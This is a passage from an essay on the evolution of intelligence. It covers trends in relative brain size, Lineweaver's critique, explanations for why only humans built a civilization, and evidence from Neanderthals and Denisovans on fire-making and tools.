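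### Driven trends and passive spreading

The highest EQ can rise over time in two ways. In a *driven* trend, something such as natural selection makes brains more likely to grow than to shrink in most lineages. In a *passive* trend, growth and shrinkage are equally likely, but brains can't shrink below some lower limit, so lineages that start near this limit can only spread upwards.

Suppose 1,000 lineages all start at the lowest possible level. In each period, one in ten moves up a level, and one in ten moves down unless it is already at the bottom. The rest stay where they are. On average, this is what happens:

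| Level | Start | After 1 period | After 2 periods | After 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 170 | 219 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 820 | 755 |

The highest level has risen from 0 to 3, although three-quarters of the lineages are still at level 0 and nothing favoured high levels over low ones. A plot of the highest level alone would show a steady climb.

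We can tell the two kinds of trend apart by looking beyond the animals with the largest brains. If a trend is driven throughout the animal kingdom, the minimum should rise along with the maximum. It hasn't, since lancelets and lampreys still have very simple brains. A driven trend should also appear in groups well above the lower limit, where brain size has plenty of room to fall.

On this second point, Venditti and colleagues found a tendency towards larger relative brain size in only three orders of mammals: primates, carnivores and rodents. The other groups they tested, including whales, bats and hoofed mammals, showed no such tendency. The tendency was strongest in primates, where brains grew along more than 80% of the branches of the family tree, while bodies grew along fewer than 65%. That looks like a driven trend, which lasted more than 55 million years and began well before hominin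 brains started to grow unusually fast. So the overall rise may be mostly passive even though selection drove it in a few groups, including ours.

But simple passive spreading does not easily produce Russell's curve. With a fixed number of lineages, the highest level rises roughly with the square root of time, so it takes four times as long to rise twice as far, whereas Russell's maximum kept doubling at regular intervals.

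One solution is to let the number of species grow, since every additional species is another chance for an unusual run of increases. If each change multiplies or divides relative brain size by some factor, and the number of species grows exponentially, the logarithm of the highest EQ will rise at a roughly constant rate, as Russell's equation describes. The number of families in the fossil record rose sharply after the dinosaurs died out, at about the same time as the highest EQ rose.

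If this is right, we don't need a special trigger to explain why clever animals arrived late. Parrots probably became clever in the tropics before the main cooling, which counts against some scientists' proposal that a cooling climate allowed birds and mammals to keep large, heat-producing brains from overheating. On a planet that already had animals, many species and a lot of time might be enough for clever ones to evolve.

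The claim about species numbers is the weak point of this explanation. Palaeontologists disagree about whether diversity has grown exponentially or levelled off, partly because younger rocks preserve more fossils. Many of the added species would also be close relatives, which don't count as independent trials. The explanation also doesn't account for the persistent growth of brain size in primates, which suggests that something about primates made larger brains more useful or reduced their drawbacks.

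### Is the trend an illusion?

Lineweaver argues that a rising curve of this kind isn't evidence of a general trend. Every species has some feature that is extreme compared with its relatives, and that feature almost always becomes less extreme as we trace it back through the species' ancestors. We chose to plot EQ because ours is the highest. A plot of nose length in the elephant's lineage over the past 200 million years would also rise steadily, but it wouldn't show that evolution tends to produce trunks.

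He also criticises how Jerison drew the best-known version of the plot. Some of its lines represent a single species, such as humans, while others represent thousands. If each group had equal weight, most of the lines would be flat. Lineweaver redrew the plot without three lineages whose EQ rose after they split from ours: dolphins, birds, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores, which he treated as one. The only growth left was on the line leading to humans.

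The objection works well against Russell's curve, but those three lineages still need an explanation. The common ancestor of living whales and dolphins had an EQ of about 1.4, and dolphins now have one of about 3.7, according to *Recurrent loss of HMGCS2 shows that ketogenesis is not essential*. Most of that growth came after whales had lost a gene needed to make ketone bodies, a reserve fuel that brains use when food is short, so a large brain can't require this fuel. Early relatives of elephants had brains about a fifth of the size expected for their bodies, whereas living elephants are above the mammal average. Parrots' brains also became larger relative to their bodies, mainly because their bodies shrank. None of these animals is our ancestor, so their brains didn't have to grow for us to exist.

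But choosing these examples introduces a milder form of the same bias. We look at dolphins, elephants and parrots because their brains are large today, so we would expect their ancestors to have had smaller ones. These examples show that large increases can happen in very different animals, but not how often they happen. Similarly, the long noses of tapirs and aardvarks, which Lineweaver also mentions, don't show that noses generally get longer.

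A fairer test is to choose whole groups without regard to how their brains turned out. Venditti and colleagues did roughly this with the orders of mammals, and most had no upward trend. The fossils that Bertrand and colleagues measured include many lineages that left no descendants, and they show a fall before the rise. Lineweaver is therefore mostly right that animals have no general tendency to become brainier. His argument is weaker if he means this to show that large brains are a fluke, because passive spreading can produce several large-brained lineages without such a tendency.

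### Did anything get there before us?

In 2019 the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank asked whether we could tell if an industrial civilization had existed on Earth millions of years before ours. They called this the *Silurian hypothesis*, after a race of intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. Buildings and machines would probably not survive that long, but skulls offer an indirect check. Brains in our own lineage grew over tens of millions of years, so an earlier species that built a civilization should have had ancestors and cousins with unusually large brains. The fossil record misses most species but shows fairly well which families existed, so it should contain some of these relatives.

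The most famous candidates are the troodontids, small bird-like dinosaurs that lived until the end of the Cretaceous. Russell described one from Alberta, about 75 million years old, that walked on two legs and had grasping hands and large, forward-facing eyes. In 1982 he and the artist Ron Séguin imagined what its descendants might have become if the dinosaurs had survived, and built a model of an upright "dinosauroid" with a large head. TetZoo's *Humanoid Dinosaurs Revisited Again* connects the idea to Russell's interest in the evolution of brain size and the possibility of intelligent aliens.

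Troodontids had the largest brains relative to body size of any dinosaurs except birds, but their ratio only matched that of ostriches and chickens. Their fossils do not show brains growing over time. Crows and parrots evolved from birds with similar relative brain sizes, but this took tens of millions more years.

Other candidates are no better. Pterosaurs had smaller brains for their size than any living bird. Ichthyosaurs looked like dolphins but had reptilian brains. *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of mammals that lived about 255 million years ago, had an EQ of 0.52, three times that of similar animals of its time but only half that of an average living mammal. Skulls show that mammals' relative brain size fell soon after the dinosaurs disappeared, when Frank suggested an early mammal might have built a civilization.

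So humans were very probably the first species on Earth to build a technological civilization. The test would miss an animal that left no skull, such as an ancient octopus, but nothing suggests that cephalopods that capable existed so long ago. The result also affects how we judge the gap between clever animals and humans. As far as the fossils show, clever animals have had only some tens of millions of years to evolve human-level intelligence. If animals as clever as crows had been common in the Jurassic, we would have to explain why none of them did so in 150 million years.

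### Where EQ misleads

These comparisons treat EQ as a rough guide to intelligence. Bertrand and colleagues provide some support for this, citing experiments in which mammals with larger relative brain sizes were better at solving problems. But EQ has body mass in the denominator, so it changes whenever body mass does. Someone who goes from 65 to 95 kilograms falls from an EQ of 7 to about 5.4 without becoming less intelligent. Similarly, parrots' EQ rose as they evolved even though their brains were getting smaller, because their bodies shrank even more.

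EQ also tends to underrate large animals. By Jerison's formula, a three-kilogram capuchin monkey with a 70-gram brain has an EQ of 2.8, while a 120-kilogram gorilla with a 500-gram brain has an EQ of 1.7. Yet great apes generally outperform monkeys in tests of reasoning. The curve that Venditti and colleagues found helps explain this, because a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts too large a brain for a large mammal. An elephant's EQ of 1.3 probably understates how exceptional its brain is.

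Another problem is that brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. Crows and parrots pack theirs especially tightly. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that a macaw's walnut-sized brain has more forebrain neurons than a macaque's lemon-sized brain. Ksepka and colleagues point out that brain volume alone therefore probably underestimates the complexity of these birds' brains. The dense packing also helps explain how a crow, with a brain weighing only a few grams, can match an ape in some tests.

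Neuron counts might therefore be a better measure for fossils too. In 2023 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated them for dinosaurs. For *Tyrannosaurus*, she estimated brain size from the skull and assumed that the neurons were packed as densely as a bird's. This gave two to three billion neurons in the main part of the forebrain, about as many as a baboon has, and she suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* had been similarly flexible in its behaviour. If she was right, complex cognition existed long before any of the eight known origins, in a predator that did not give rise to a civilization.

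Kai Caspar and colleagues challenged both steps in 2024. In crocodiles, soft tissue and fluid take up much of the space inside the braincase. The same may have been true of large dinosaurs, in which case the *Tyrannosaurus* brain was smaller than the cavity suggests. Its neurons may also have been packed more like a reptile's than a bird's. Caspar's team estimated that it had between about 250 million and 1.7 billion neurons, depending on such assumptions. They also argued that we could not infer an animal's behavior from even an accurate count, because the same number of neurons can do very different things depending on how they connect.

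Caspar and colleagues have the stronger case, since nobody can measure how densely a *Tyrannosaurus* brain was packed with neurons, and the estimate depends heavily on that density. The same uncertainty applies to troodontids, which were much closer to birds. Their chicken-like EQ makes it unlikely that they were as clever as crows, but their brains could still have been unusually dense with neurons. Skull measurements are most reliable for comparing close relatives of similar size, whose neurons were probably packed about equally densely. They are therefore better evidence for brain growth within the primates or the whales than for any particular dinosaur being as clever as a monkey.

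## Why only one lineage reached human-level intelligence

Parrots, crows, elephants, whales, two groups of monkeys, and octopuses and their relatives have each had fairly complex brains for very roughly 20 million years. None of them has developed farming, writing or metal smelting. The human lineage developed all three within about eight million years of splitting from the chimpanzee lineage. There are at least five explanations for the difference, and they imply very different things about how hard it was to get from fairly complex brains to human-level intelligence.

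| Explanation | What stopped the other lineages | What to expect on other planets with clever animals |
|---|---|---|
| An improbable change | They needed a rare change that only our ancestors had | Almost none would produce a civilization |
| Too little time | Nothing, and some may still get there | Most would, eventually |
| High costs | More intelligence wasn't worth its price | A few would, where unusual conditions made it pay |
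| A missing combination | Each lacked something, such as hands or long lives | It depends how often the right traits occur together |
| Pre-emption | Humans got there first and took the niche | Many would, but usually with one such species on each |

Carter favoured an improbable change as the explanation. He proposed only one or two hard steps, and one of his candidates was a final breakthrough in the development of the brain. Mills and colleagues found the origin of *Homo sapiens* on every later list of hard steps they surveyed. But they point out that people call such events improbable mainly because they happened once, which is the fact we are trying to explain.

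### The isolated continents

Lineweaver thinks that continental drift has already tested whether animals tend to become more like us. The supercontinent Pangaea began to break up about 180 million years ago, and the animals on the separate pieces then evolved largely on their own. In an interview for *Revisiting The Science Behind Planet Of The Apes* (Mullen, 2008), he counted half a dozen such experiments, including South America, Australia, Madagascar, India and New Zealand. They lasted between 10 and 100 million years. By his estimate, our brains took only two or three million years to diverge from those of the other apes, so many of these experiments ran for ten to thirty times that long. None produced a human-like species, and he argued that none even produced an animal more human-like than those it started with.

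Two astronomers have since checked how long animals on different continents evolved separately. The Conversation's *What biological clocks and geological rocks tell us about life in space* describes how they used magnetic minerals in rocks to date when the continents separated, and differences in DNA to date when the animals on them diverged. The dates agreed once the astronomers excluded species that could easily cross the sea. They had not yet measured how fast, if at all, animals on each continent had evolved towards human-like intelligence.

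The comparison with two or three million years is unfair because that period starts with an ape, and primate brains had already been growing for more than 50 million years by then. If we count from the earliest primates, our ancestors took about 66 million years. South America had about one and a half times as long, and most of the other land masses had about as long or less.

These landmasses also started with different animals. For most of its history, New Zealand had no land mammals except bats. Australia had marsupials and no primates. South America had no monkeys until some arrived from Africa 30 or 40 million years ago, probably on floating vegetation. Madagascar is the best evidence for Lineweaver's view. Lemurs there have had hands and trees to live in for tens of millions of years, but they still have smaller brains for their body size than most monkeys.

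But Madagascar is small, so it has fewer species and smaller populations in which something unusual could evolve. Africa and Eurasia together cover about 85 million square kilometres, while South America, Australia, Madagascar and New Zealand together cover about 26 million. If the chance of producing a civilization were proportional to area, the first one would arise in Africa or Eurasia about three times in four.

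Lineweaver also goes too far in saying that nothing on these continents became more human-like. Capuchins evolved in South America and learned to crack nuts with stones. New Zealand's kea and the cockatoos of the Australian region are clever too. The test is decent evidence that a continent full of animals won't reliably produce people within 50 million years. It is much weaker evidence about how close clever animals would come to human intelligence, because most of these places had few clever animals, and not for long.

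### Whether humans shut the others out

Lineweaver asks what occupied the "intelligence niche" one or two billion years ago, if there was one. Presumably nothing did, but a niche normally stays empty until something evolves the traits it requires. For example, nothing flew before insects did, even though there was already air to fly in.

A better question is whether humans now prevent other species from evolving human-level intelligence. When Mullen suggested to Lineweaver that species tend to grow more intelligent, Lineweaver said some of his students think all species are heading that way and humans are merely first. He replied that humans hadn't stopped any species in New Zealand, Australia or South America from building radio telescopes, and those species had a long time to do it. This is right about the past. People reached New Zealand only about 750 years ago, and hominins left Africa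 only about two million years ago, so they can't have held back parrots or elephants in other places before they arrived.

Pre-emption therefore can't explain why no other species built a civilization earlier, and it isn't needed to explain why we are alone now. Farming is about 10,000 years old, and two unrelated species would be very unlikely to take it up within the same 10,000 years, even if the step were fairly easy.

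Human dominance matters more for whether a second species reaches human-level intelligence in the future. Dornhaus notes in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* that domesticated mammals now outweigh wild land mammals by about ten to one. A second species would have to evolve on a planet that humans have mostly taken over, so if none ever does, we won't learn much about how hard human-level intelligence is to evolve. Lineweaver allows that the first animals with heads may similarly have suppressed any later evolution of heads, though he thinks this would be difficult to establish.

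### Brains that don't pay for themselves

A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. Dornhaus adds drawbacks of intelligence that are easier to overlook, such as the time an animal spends learning and the mistakes it makes in the meantime. Some solitary bees in the American Southwest feed on a single kind of cactus. They hatch able to recognise its flowers and waste almost no time on anything else. A young bumblebee has to learn what a flower is, which may take quite a while, so its approach is better only where flowers vary.

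Animals also need something reliable to learn from. Sticklebacks that live near lake beds navigate well by landmarks, but those in open water, where there are no dependable landmarks, never evolved the skill. On this account, crows stayed at their level of intelligence because their brains had grown to the point where a further increase would have done more harm than good.

The question is then why human intelligence kept increasing. Dornhaus finds the usual explanations weak. Life on the African savannah doesn't explain it, because many other large mammals live there, including other primates, and none of them evolved human-level intelligence. Large social groups may explain big brains in primates, but they predict brain evolution poorly in carnivores, birds and insects. Early human populations did not grow as their brains did, and may even have shrunk to very low numbers. This is weaker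 evidence against an advantage from bigger brains than it seems, since a trait can spread because its owners have more children than their neighbours, even if the population doesn't grow.

Dornhaus prefers sexual selection as the explanation. If members of a species choose mates for some feature, such as a peacock's tail, it can become extravagant even though it doesn't help them survive. Human intelligence would be "the peacock's tail of primates". This would explain why our brains grew so fast, why our close relatives' brains didn't, and why nobody can agree on what the extra intelligence was originally for. Human-level intelligence would be rare for the same reason any particular ornament is rare.

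The mate-choice account has trouble meeting Dornhaus's own standard that a real explanation should predict how intelligent other species will be. Mate choice is common, and the theory doesn't predict which animals will choose mates for intelligence. Men and women are also about equally intelligent, whereas only male peafowl have the long tails. Choosiness by both sexes could explain the equal intelligence, but it makes the peacock a less helpful comparison. Our ancestors' brains expanded during the same two or three million years in which they came to rely on stone tools, so their intelligence was probably useful for something besides courtship.

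Klotz instead considers how intelligence might harm a lineage. The longest-lasting lineages on Earth lack general intelligence, and an ability that helps individuals may still make their lineage die out sooner. This might explain why intelligent species don't last, but not why they fail to appear, because natural selection can't eliminate a trait for harm it will do to distant descendants. The fossil record also shows no sign of earlier species that reached our level of intelligence and died out.

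### Culture that pays only once others have it

Many animals learn from each other, including rats, pigeons, chimpanzees and octopuses (Boyd and Richerson 1996), but cumulative culture is much rarer. Boyd and Richerson's *Why culture is common, but cultural evolution is rare* presents two mathematical models of how the capacity for cumulative culture could evolve. In both, the capacity was much easier to maintain once most of the population had it than to establish.

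An animal with a talent for copying complicated techniques gains nothing if there are none to copy, but it still has to feed the extra brain. Suppose, for illustration, that the talent reduces an animal's expected offspring by 2%, and that its benefit rises in proportion to the share of the population that has it, reaching 10% when everyone does. The talent then gives a net benefit only when more than a fifth of the population has it, but a new mutation starts with one animal. Biologists call this a *fitness valley*. The population would be better off if the talent were common, but selection works against it while it is rare.

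A lineage could cross the fitness valley in several ways. In a small group, chance can make a slightly harmful trait common. The talent might also have been useful at first for something else, such as predicting what rivals were about to do. Mate choice could also have favored it, and sexual selection may be more convincing as an explanation of how the valley was crossed than of the whole human brain. We don't know how often any of these things happens, so the valley makes it plausible that cumulative culture is rare, but we can't use it to estimate how rare.

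In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) used a model to try to explain how hominin brains more than tripled in size in a few million years. They suggest a loop in which bigger brains can hold more learned knowledge, and more knowledge worth learning makes bigger brains more useful. According to Basava and colleagues, the loop led to runaway growth like that seen in humans only within a narrow range of the model's parameters.

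The model also produced large brains by a separate route that involved no social learning, and Basava and colleagues had this route in mind when they studied cephalopods. If octopuses took this route, they were never on the way to cumulative culture, so their failure to reach it is weak evidence about how hard it is for a crow or a chimpanzee to do so.

*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) is a little more encouraging. In its simulations, the same kind of runaway growth could occur in a social species whose members occasionally invented useful but mentally demanding behaviours. It was more likely when some of those behaviours helped the individual and others helped the group, and it could then happen under varying levels of competition and migration between groups.

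We can't infer that an outcome is improbable in nature just because it occurs under a narrow range of conditions in a model. We would also need to know how many real species fall within that range, and nobody has measured that.

### Language as a narrow path

Language is the other favourite candidate for a bottleneck, since it lets people pass on far more than they could by demonstration. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) argues that language was hard to evolve for the same reason as the genetic code. A code and its interpreter are each useless without the other. In a cell, genes specify the molecules that read genes. Words mean something only to people who have learned them, mostly from others who already talk.

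Prokopenko and colleagues call a transition an *algorithmic bottleneck* if it meets three conditions. Symbols must stand for something, some machinery must turn them into results, and the information in the symbols must help to build or maintain that machinery. The symbols form a code, *C*, that specifies the machinery, or interpreter, *I* = *f*(*C*), and the interpreter's activity reproduces the code, *C* = *g*(*I*). A working system satisfies both equations at once, so *C* = *g*(*f*(*C*)). These equations define what evolution had to reach, but not how many starting points lead there.

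Prokopenko and colleagues use two games from game theory. In the first, speakers would save effort by using one word for everything, but listeners would prefer a separate word for each thing. The second is the Stag Hunt, a standard game about trust. Suppose hunters who work together get a stag worth 4 to each of them, anyone can catch a hare worth 3 alone, and someone who hunts a stag without help gets nothing. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of the others will do it too. Cooperation spreads above that level and dies out below it.

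Prokopenko and colleagues then link the two games. Shared words make joint hunts easier to organise, and successful hunts reward people for sharing words. A decline in either can also cause a decline in the other. They argue that the linked game may contain a *saddle*, a state that draws populations in from some directions and pushes them away in others. A ball rolled along a ridge behaves similarly, falling off the side unless it starts on exactly the right line. Few lineages would stay on such a path long enough to acquire language.

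The results for the separate games are solid, but they come from earlier work. Prokopenko and colleagues don't write down payoffs for the linked game or solve it, and they describe the saddle as a conjecture. They also say that they haven't simulated how evolution approached either threshold, and that they may see obstacles that aren't general because they are judging from Earth's history alone.

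A saddle point would not be enough to make language rare either. The ordinary Stag Hunt has an unstable tipping point of this kind, and how often cooperation wins depends on how many populations start on each side of it, as Prokopenko and colleagues acknowledge. Small groups can also cross the tipping point more easily by chance. If each member of a band of ten tossed a coin to choose between stag and hare, about one band in 18 would have eight or more stag hunters. With thousands of bands over thousands of generations, some would cross the threshold by luck, and their habits could then spread.

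Simple language may also have been useful immediately in one situation. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry, whose work Prokopenko and colleagues discuss, suggested that early *Homo erectus* ran short of fruit but had plenty of large carcasses within reach. Whoever found a carcass would have had to tell others what it was and where, recruit them, and work closely with them to exploit it, with little opportunity for anyone to cheat. Honeybees solve a similar problem with the waggle dance, which they use to direct other bees to distant flowers. But a bee can't dance "not there" or put one message inside another, so communicating about distant food doesn't lead to full language by itself.

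Recent work has found language-like structure in the calls of some birds and in whale song. Prokopenko and colleagues take this as a sign that many lineages approach the threshold and then fall back. But the evidence would look the same if those lineages were still approaching the threshold and hadn't yet had time to cross it.

### Was something missing?

Dornhaus thinks human-like intelligence is a combination of very flexible behaviour, abstract thought and life in large, highly cooperative societies, rather than a single faculty. Other animals have some of these traits without the rest. Many insects cooperate more than we do, and some fairly intelligent animals live alone.

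Technology also has practical requirements that various animals don't meet. Dolphins have no hands and can't light a fire, and most octopuses die before their young could learn anything from them. This explanation doesn't require a freak event. If a civilization needs three traits, and each occurs independently in half of all clever lineages, then one lineage in eight will have all three, which is the proportion we see.

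Capuchins and chimpanzees live on land in social groups and have hands and fairly long lives, yet they haven't reached human-level intelligence. We can keep adding requirements, such as language or a taste for teaching, until only humans meet them all, but then we are only describing humans. To explain the difference, we would have to identify the missing trait in advance and show that animals with it get closer to human intelligence.

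### Counting the failures

None of these explanations comes with a probability, so we can instead consider how long other clever lineages have gone without reaching human-level intelligence. We exclude the apes because anyone making this calculation must belong to a lineage that succeeded. If each of the seven remaining groups has been clever for about 20 million years, together they have had 140 million lineage-years without a success.

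Statisticians use the *rule of three* for such cases. If something hasn't happened in *n* units of observation, we can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*n*. This is because, at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* units is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Here *n* is 140, counting in millions of years, so the rate is probably below about 0.02 per lineage per million years, and a clever lineage probably takes more than about 50 million years, on average, to produce a civilization.

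That rules out a quick and easy step, but leaves a vast range of slower rates possible. Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so we can ask what each rate would imply if seven such lineages had that long to themselves.

| Successes per lineage per million years | Chance of no success so far | Chance of at least one in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6% | practically certain |
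| 0.001 | 87% | 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 7% |

At a rate of 0.001, we would expect to see no other civilization today, but one would almost certainly arise eventually. At a hundredth of that rate, one probably never would. The chance of seeing the seven failures is 87% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower one, so they barely help us decide between the two.

The calculation depends on rough assumptions. It treats the rate as the same in every lineage and constant over time, which would be wrong if brains are still growing or if flowering plants, grasslands or ice ages changed the odds. Twenty million years is too long for some groups and may be too short for others. The calculation also counts dolphins and octopuses as real candidates, but the more reasons we find that an animal could never have built a civilization, the less we can infer about the others from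 its failure. If only the two groups of monkeys had a realistic chance, the total drops to 40 million lineage-years and the limit rises to 0.075, or one success in about 13 million years.

The calculation also assumes that humans came first. If the first civilization on a planet always prevents a second, whoever does the counting will find that no other lineage succeeded, whether the step is easy or hard. In that case, only the time it took is evidence of how hard the step was. If it were easy, some other lineage would usually have taken it before us, so the date of our arrival still limits how high the rate could be.

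The absence of other civilizations is fair evidence against the view that clever animals soon evolve into something like us, but very weak evidence that they seldom do so at all. Mayr and Lineweaver are justified in concluding that it doesn't happen quickly, but both tend to write as if they had shown that it rarely happens.

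## What extinct human relatives show about how singular human intelligence was

The other clever lineages may have been too far from human-level intelligence for us to learn much about the last step from their failure. Some of our extinct relatives were much closer. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. The Denisovans, whom geneticists first recognised in 2010 from a finger bone in a Siberian cave, lived further east. Both were hominins, species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, and had brains about as large as ours.

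If Neanderthals had minds like ours, how they got them matters just as much. They may have inherited such minds from an ancestor they shared with us, in which case these minds evolved only once. They may have evolved them separately, which would suggest that the last step was fairly easy for animals like our ancestors. Or perhaps Neanderthals never had such minds, and only *Homo sapiens* did.

### How separate the lineages were

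Ancient DNA is the best evidence of when these groups separated. The anthropologist John Hawks writes in *The problem skulls from Yunxian* that the ancestors of Neanderthals and Denisovans split from the African ancestors of living people about 750,000 years ago. Neanderthals and Denisovans then split from each other more than 600,000 years ago. If an ability arose on both sides after the first split, it evolved twice, unless one group got it from the other.

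Recent work on skulls suggests a different family tree. In 2025 Xiaobo Feng and colleagues published a digital reconstruction of a distorted skull from Yunxian in central China. They assigned it to *Homo longi*, a species other researchers had named after a large skull from Harbin, in the north-east. They estimated that Denisovans and modern humans last shared an ancestor about 1.32 million years ago, and that Neanderthals had branched off about 1.38 million years ago, according to Smithsonian magazine. This would make us more closely related to *Homo longi* than to Neanderthals, as Bower notes in *An ancient Chinese skull might change how we see our human roots*. Chris Stringer, one of Feng's co-authors, told the Natural History Museum that all five groups of large-brained humans from the last 800,000 years seem to go back more than a million years.

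The DNA contradicts much of this. Mitochondrial DNA from the Harbin skull matches that of known Denisovans, and the skull's proteins also look more Denisovan than Neanderthal or modern. Whole genomes show that Denisovans were closer to Neanderthals than to us. The genomes also put the split at little more than half the age Feng's team estimated. Hawks trusts the genomes and points out that skulls from different groups overlap a great deal in size and shape. Feng's team also left out a third Yunxian skull, found in 2022 and reportedly in better condition.

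Another study suggests that skull shape is an uncertain guide to ancestry. In *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping*, Mishol, Herzlinger and colleagues (2025) used differences in gene regulation to predict what Denisovans looked like. The three skulls that best matched their prediction were Harbin, Dali (also from China) and Kabwe 1, which is from Zambia, thousands of kilometres from any confirmed Denisovan.

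The age of the Yunxian skulls is uncertain too. Earlier estimates ranged from about 600,000 to 1.1 million years, but one team now dates them to about 1.77 million years and calls them *Homo erectus* (University of Hawaiʻi, 2026). Stringer told Live Science that such an early date would not fit the rest of the fossil record. For now, the DNA dates are the safer basis for deciding which events were independent.

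Even if those dates are right, the lineages were never completely separate. Most people whose recent ancestors lived outside Africa have roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA, and about 5% of Papuans' DNA probably came from Denisovans. Neanderthals also received genes. Their Y chromosomes sequenced so far descend from a population more closely related to modern humans, which must have interbred with Neanderthals long after the original split. The common ancestors of Neanderthals and Denisovans had interbred with a "superarchaic" population that separated from other humans more than two million years ago. Hawks suggests that similar mixing could explain why Denisovan skulls look so much like those of earlier humans.

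Useful genes, and perhaps useful techniques, could therefore have passed between groups that seem separate on a family tree. Interbreeding is also weak evidence that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had similar minds, since people with a Neanderthal parent grew up and had children in *Homo sapiens* groups. But natural selection later removed much of the Neanderthal DNA, and some long stretches of our genome have almost none. One of these stretches contains *FOXP2*, a gene involved in speech, although Neanderthals had the same two changes to its protein that distinguish ours from a chimpanzee's.

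### Large brains on several branches

The earliest hominins had brains of about 350 millilitres. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* both reached roughly 1,350 to 1,500 millilitres, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Neanderthal averages are often slightly above those of people today, but our own species' brains averaged about 1,499 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age and have shrunk since. Neanderthals also had heavier bodies and longer, lower brains, so similar brain volume doesn't establish that the two species were equally able.

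Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, asked whether brains grew gradually within each species or jumped when new species appeared. They used 285 measurements of skull capacity and repeated their analysis on 1,000 possible family trees and sets of dates to allow for uncertainty about both. They found that brains grew relative to bodies over time within species. Differences in brain size between species tracked body size, and after accounting for this, the researchers found no separate tendency for later species to have larger brains. Growth within species was slow in early hominins such as *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in more recent species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

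Brains kept growing on branches of the human family tree that had already separated, as we'd expect if the same pressures acted on all of them. This counts against the idea that a single lucky mutation gave *Homo sapiens* a large brain. Püschel and colleagues say the acceleration in brain growth fits a feedback loop between brains and culture, technology or language, like the one in Muthukrishna and colleagues' model.

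Others see a less steady pattern. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped skulls into 100,000-year periods and found two bursts of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each after a long period of little change. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also describes frequent pauses, and argues that social pressures within species should have produced smoother growth. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers assign skulls to species, since reassigning a few large skulls can turn a gradual trend into a jump. Püschel and colleagues tried alternative classifications and got the same overall result.

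Gingerich's dates also make the dispute over the family tree matter less for brain size. The second burst of brain growth he dated began at about the time of the split estimated from DNA, and well after the split that Feng's team proposed. On either tree, then, much of the final growth happened separately in Neanderthals and in our ancestors. But as with the monkeys and apes, both lineages may have started with the same advantages, in this case hands, stone tools and a diet that included meat.

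### Fire, glue and ornaments

In December 2025, archaeologists reported the oldest good evidence that anyone could make fire. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch of reddened soil, about half a metre across, in a former clay pit at Barnham in eastern England. The patch was on a land surface more than 400,000 years old, and four heat-shattered hand axes lay nearby. Some of the soil had reached more than 750°C. When the researchers heated similar soil in a laboratory, it came closest to matching the patch's magnetic properties after 12 or more separate four-hour heatings. A wildfire wouldn't normally burn the same small spot repeatedly.

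Repeated burning at Barnham shows that people tended fires there, though they could have collected the flames from a wildfire. The evidence that they made fire is two small pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck with flint. Pyrite is very rare in the area. Geologists had examined more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region, including over 33,000 from around Barnham, and none was pyrite. Davis and colleagues conclude that people brought the pyrite to the site to light fires.

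The weakest part of the evidence is the connection between the pyrite and the hearth. One piece lay about 45 metres away, among flint that had been in a fire, and the other may have moved from its original position. Neither is reported to have marks from striking. Deliberate fire-making is still the best explanation for why such a rare mineral turned up twice at a site with repeated fires, but that explanation rests on two fragments.

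Barnham has no human bones, but its date makes early Neanderthals the most likely fire-makers. Davis and colleagues think the ancestors of Denisovans and of *Homo sapiens* probably developed similar skills in this period, but they report no comparable fire-making sites from Asia or Africa. People had used fire in South Africa and Israel by about 800,000 years ago, before these lineages split, according to DNA evidence. Their common ancestor may therefore have known how to keep a fire going, while its descendants learned to light fires independently or from each other.

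Archaeologists also disagree about whether all later Neanderthals could make fire. Some have argued that only modern humans could, and that Neanderthals had to rely on wildfires, as Brittingham and colleagues (2019) explain in *Geochemical Evidence for the Control of Fire by Middle Palaeolithic Hominins*. The main evidence that Neanderthals could make fire was wear on French hand axes about 50,000 years old, which looked like the result of striking pyrite. *Use it or lose it*, a 2025 modelling study, objects that nobody found traces of pyrite on the axes, and that the person who made the experimental marks for comparison knew what they were supposed to show. The Barnham evidence makes it harder to argue that Neanderthals lacked the intelligence to make fire, but it doesn't show that every later group made fire, because small groups can lose a skill.

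Glue is another sign of planning. By about 200,000 years ago, people in Europe were attaching stone points to handles, and some used tar made by heating birch bark. Patrick Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2019 that this tar also forms when bark burns beside a flat stone. People could therefore have discovered it by accident, so the tar alone doesn't prove that they used a carefully controlled process, as archaeologists once believed it did. In 2023 Schmidt's team found chemical signs that Neanderthals at one German site had used a harder, underground method, which someone would have been less likely to discover by chance.

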